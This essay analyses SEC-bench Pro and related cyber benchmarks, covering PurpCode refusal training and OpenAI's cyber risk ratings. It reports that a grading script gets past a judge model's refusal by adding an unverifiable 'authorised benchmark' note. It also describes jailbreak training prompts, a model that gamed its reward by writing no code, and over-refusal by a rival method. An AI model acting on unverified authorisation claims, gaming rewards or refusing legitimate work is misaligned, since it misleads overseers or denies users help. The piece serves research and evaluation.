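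About half of the benchmark's V8 tasks involve the same link. Their expected error is a sandbox violation, and V8's testing tools let the PoC read and write anything inside the sandbox, as if the attacker had already used the first flaw. An agent that solves one of these tasks can break the sandbox once someone else has exploited that first flaw.

SEC-bench Pro also requires a PoC only to trigger a flaw, not to exploit it. Epoch AI describes the scoring of ExploitBench, another benchmark of V8 flaws, as a ladder that runs from reaching the faulty code, to causing a crash, to assembling the parts of an exploit, to running code of the attacker's choice. SEC-bench Pro covers the first two steps. *ExploitGym* tests the later ones by giving agents an input that triggers a flaw and asking them to extend it into a working exploit. Its 898 tasks include flaws in V8 and the Linux kernel.

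For the sandbox escape, Lee and colleagues showed that the flaw was exploitable, not just that it caused a crash. They reported it to Google, which fixed it immediately and paid them $20,000.

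## How the papers treat misuse and how others use the scores

Reporting the V8 sandbox escape to Google gave the company a chance to fix it before attackers learned of it. Misuse otherwise hardly appears in the SEC-bench work. Neither the 2025 preprint nor the July 2026 version of SEC-bench Pro contains an ethics statement, an impact statement or any discussion of who else might use the tools.

### Misuse in the SEC-bench papers

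In the 2025 paper, Lee and colleagues call their tasks "security engineering" and name only technical limitations. The SEC-bench Pro paper lists two threats to its validity, that the judge may make mistakes and that the flaws may not be typical. Lee and colleagues mention attackers mainly when explaining why browsers and kernels matter.

In 2025 the best agent produced a PoC for 18% of the flaws. The authors treated that as a shortfall on the way to more autonomous agents, but someone worried about misuse would have found it reassuring. The authors also cite earlier research in which only 4.2% of 75,807 CVEs had public exploit code within a year. They treat this scarcity as an obstacle to building benchmarks, but it also hinders attackers, and a pipeline that makes PoCs for a few dollars would help them get around it. The authors don't discuss this risk, though they could reasonably have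 replied that the flaws were already public and mostly fixed.

The SEC-bench Pro paper treats safeguards as a practical difficulty. The team used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, which is not covered by the verification programme that clears users of newer Claude models for offensive security work. The newer models' guardrails blocked the tasks, so the team used Opus 4.6 instead. If the judge model refuses to assess a PoC, the grading program repeats the request with a note that this is an authorised benchmark. The note is true, but the model cannot check it, and an attacker could make the same claim.

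### PurpCode: training a model to refuse

Zhang has also worked directly on refusals, as one of 14 co-authors on *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a coding model trained to refuse help with cyberattacks, write code without vulnerabilities, and still answer legitimate questions. The team won the defenders' prize in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, where some university teams built coding models and others attacked them.

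The training has two stages.

1. In rule learning, the model receives a request together with written rules on what it may and may not provide. It works out what the user wants, checks the rules, and then answers, refuses or helps with the safe part. Automatic checks discard insecure code, wrong code and help with attacks, and the team fine-tunes the model on the answers that remain.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each of a larger set of requests, and the same kinds of check decide the reward.

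At first, the second stage rewarded any answer without insecure code, and the model learned that writing no code always counted as secure. The team then changed the rule for these tasks so that secure code receives the full reward, a refusal receives 0.8, and insecure code receives nothing. The training also includes ordinary security questions on which a refusal counts as a failure.

All this required about 93,000 basic attack prompts and another 33,500 jailbreaks, which are requests reworded to get past a model's refusals. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote many of them. In the paper's statement on responsible red-teaming, the authors write that they ran no functioning malware and reviewed any attack data before releasing it. This statement is the closest thing to a policy on misuse in these three papers.

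The table compares the finished model with two commercial models of the time. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | PurpCode-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no help with attacks (contest prompts) | 98.2 | 91.8 | 96.4 |
| Wrote secure code (contest prompts) | 77.6 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| Answered harmless requests that resemble attacks | 92.7 | 96.1 | 92.5 |
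| Answered harmless coding requests with secure code | 93.5 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| Resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages | 87.8 | 95.1 | Not tested |

PurpCode did worse than Claude on the last test, probably because its reinforcement learning used only single messages.

The training may have done little to make the model refuse help with attacks. In a controlled experiment on a smaller model, 96.1% of responses to the contest prompts already gave no such help before any training, and 96.8% gave none afterwards. On a second test of the same ability, the figure fell from 99.1% to 96.2%, which the paper attributes to chance. Gains elsewhere were much larger. The share of secure code rose from 47.9% to 79.3%, and the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that the model answered rose from 90.1% to 97.9%. An earlier method, SafeCoder, scored 99.5% on refusing help with attacks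 but answered only 26.3% of those harmless requests, which shows that a model can look very safe by refusing nearly everything.

PurpCode's rules also conflict with SEC-bench. They forbid explaining how to carry out an attack, "including identifying code vulnerabilities", and the judge counts working exploit code as a violation even if the answer calls it educational. A model that followed these rules strictly would probably refuse many of the PoC tasks that Zhang's group uses to measure progress. The harmless requests in the tests are mostly basic questions and innocent programming tasks, so they don't show whether the model would help a maintainer who needs an input that crashes last month's release. An attacker could send the same request, so AI companies have started to check who is asking as well as what they ask for.

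### A selling point and a risk measure

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests and is available only to verified defenders. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, compared with 63.1% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The scores were 85.6% and 81.8% on CyberGym, where agents reproduce known flaws, and 39.5% and 25.95% on ExploitGym.

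In the announcement, OpenAI mainly argues that defenders can now find flaws faster than they can patch them. But none of the three benchmarks tests patching. Two measure steps that attackers and defenders share, and the third measures exploitation. The scores show that the model is more capable, but whether it helps defenders depends on who gets access and what they do with it. OpenAI offers some evidence of what people do with it from a five-day sprint with open-source maintainers, in which researchers using OpenAI's tools found hundreds of issues to review and merged dozens of patches.

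The press used CyberGym scores to rank models. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. A gap that small may not hold under a different grading rule. On the V8 tasks in SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 49 to 23, but Lee and colleagues found that the result would have been 18 to 17 under a before-and-after rule like CyberGym's. That rule probably works better on CyberGym's simpler programs, though.

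OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses the same benchmark in a risk assessment. It rates models under the Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. A model is rated High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is rated Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given a general goal.

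OpenAI tied some of its tests to these two levels and listed SEC-bench Pro, ExploitGym and ExploitBench as "Informational". Those three have no threshold and serve to compare models, so no score on SEC-bench Pro could by itself have changed the rating. OpenAI's launch page reportedly gave SEC-bench Pro scores of 71.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, and 45.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also used SEC-bench Pro on the page to advertise the gains from running four or sixteen agents in parallel.

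VulnLMP, the test that OpenAI did tie to the Critical level, is much closer to a real attack. The model spends days looking for new flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, and a crash counts only as a lead. Sol found credible memory errors and sometimes gained partial control of the program, such as the ability to change its memory, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI rated Sol High. According to OpenAI, the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads to pursue and at turning crashes into control of the program.

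### Three scores for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 now had three different scores on what looked like one benchmark.

| Published by | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 63.1% | Version not stated |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 45.8% | Probably 183 browser tasks |
| Lee and colleagues, July 2026 | 58.4% | 344 browser and Linux tasks |

In the system card, OpenAI states that it ran the May version of the benchmark, which has no Linux tasks. The 45.8% presumably comes from the same run, so the drop between June and July doesn't mean the model got worse. In the paper, GPT-5.5 solved 95 of the 207 browser tasks, or 45.9%, which fits this explanation. The match is partly luck, because the two sets of browser tasks differ.

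The June figure probably includes Linux results from earlier runs, in which the agent had internet access and administrator rights. Lee and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those runs, compared with 106 under the final rules. Adding 122 to the 95 browser tasks it solved gives 217 out of 344, or 63.1%, which matches the June figure. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, and the match could be a coincidence. If it is right, the June score includes Linux tasks on which the agent could look up the published fix, and the 69.8% for GPT-5.5-Cyber might too.

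Only scores from the same run and the same version are safe to compare. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 69.8% in June and Sol's 71.2% in July are only 1.4 points apart, but Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 25 points in the July comparison, while GPT-5.5-Cyber had beaten it by less than 7 in June. Sol's own score changed to 79.1% in the table that noze reproduces from OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

### From High to Critical

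Astra, which scored 85.4% in that table, was the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that level, citing internal evaluations and expert assessments. By the release on 3 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new exploits for them without anyone directing the individual steps.

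A high score on SEC-bench Pro could not have established this, because the benchmark uses known flaws and doesn't ask for exploits. Its scores also barely reflected the change, with Astra only 6 points ahead of Sol. On a version of ExploitBench labelled June–August 2026, presumably because it uses flaws from those months, the table in noze has Astra at 39.0% and Sol apparently at 11.5%. OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without the safeguards that ordinary users face, so those scores measure the model's capabilities rather than what a customer can get it to do.

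### PoC scores as a warning

An attacker must trigger a memory flaw before using it, so a rising PoC score means one necessary step is getting easier. The events of 2026 fit this reading. Sol's jump on SEC-bench Pro came in July. In August, Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had used a related model to find two unknown flaws in V8, which together allowed an escape from the browser's sandbox. Astra's Critical rating followed in September.

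But three models from one company are weak evidence, and nearly any hard coding test would have shown the same rise. The scores also don't show at what point a model becomes dangerous. Sol was below the Critical level at 79.1% and Astra was above it at 85.4%, but nobody could have known in advance which score would separate them. The scores are better suited to showing that a model needs harder tests than to replacing those tests, and OpenAI's "Informational" label seems about right.

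Sceptics can point out that a model able to crash a program may not be able to exploit it. This was a good reason not to panic about Sol, but it is a weaker one now. VulnLMP supports the sceptics, as does ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 succeeded on only about a quarter of the tasks even though each one supplied an input that triggered the flaw. But even in July, OpenAI noted that Sol had gained partial control through a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program, and Astra's rating two months later was for developing exploits.

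The problem with administrator rights is also a weaker reason to discount the Linux results than it seems, because it affected the earlier round of runs. For the final 77% result, Lee and colleagues required PoCs for 98 of the 137 flaws to work from an ordinary user's account, and GPT-5.5 solved 78 of those. Most of these PoCs relied on user namespaces, a feature that gives an ordinary program some administrator-like powers inside a confined area. Some systems restrict this feature, so the PoCs would not work everywhere.

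Another objection is that SEC-bench Pro tells the agent which files to search and what type of flaw they contain. The security company Irregular removed this help. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes its FrontierCyber challenges, which use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Sol solved 19 of 197, and none of the nine hardest. It found serious zero-days in widely used systems, though GPT-5.5 had already found the worst of them. The ability therefore carries over to new flaws, but at a rate far below 71%.

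OpenAI argues that releasing such models helps defenders more than attackers. In the system card, it describes GPT-5.6 as better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and adds that this advantage may narrow. The claim is plausible for July 2026, but it depends on defenders installing correct patches before attackers catch up, and many patches that pass the usual checks are wrong.

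A model can also be dangerous in ways that PoC scores don't measure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Sol access to a simulated company network and told it to attack. Sol completed all 32 steps of the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended business networks once it was inside, but cautioned that real networks are larger and more complex. An intruder who gets in with a stolen password may not need a new memory flaw, and SEC-bench Pro doesn't test that kind of attack.
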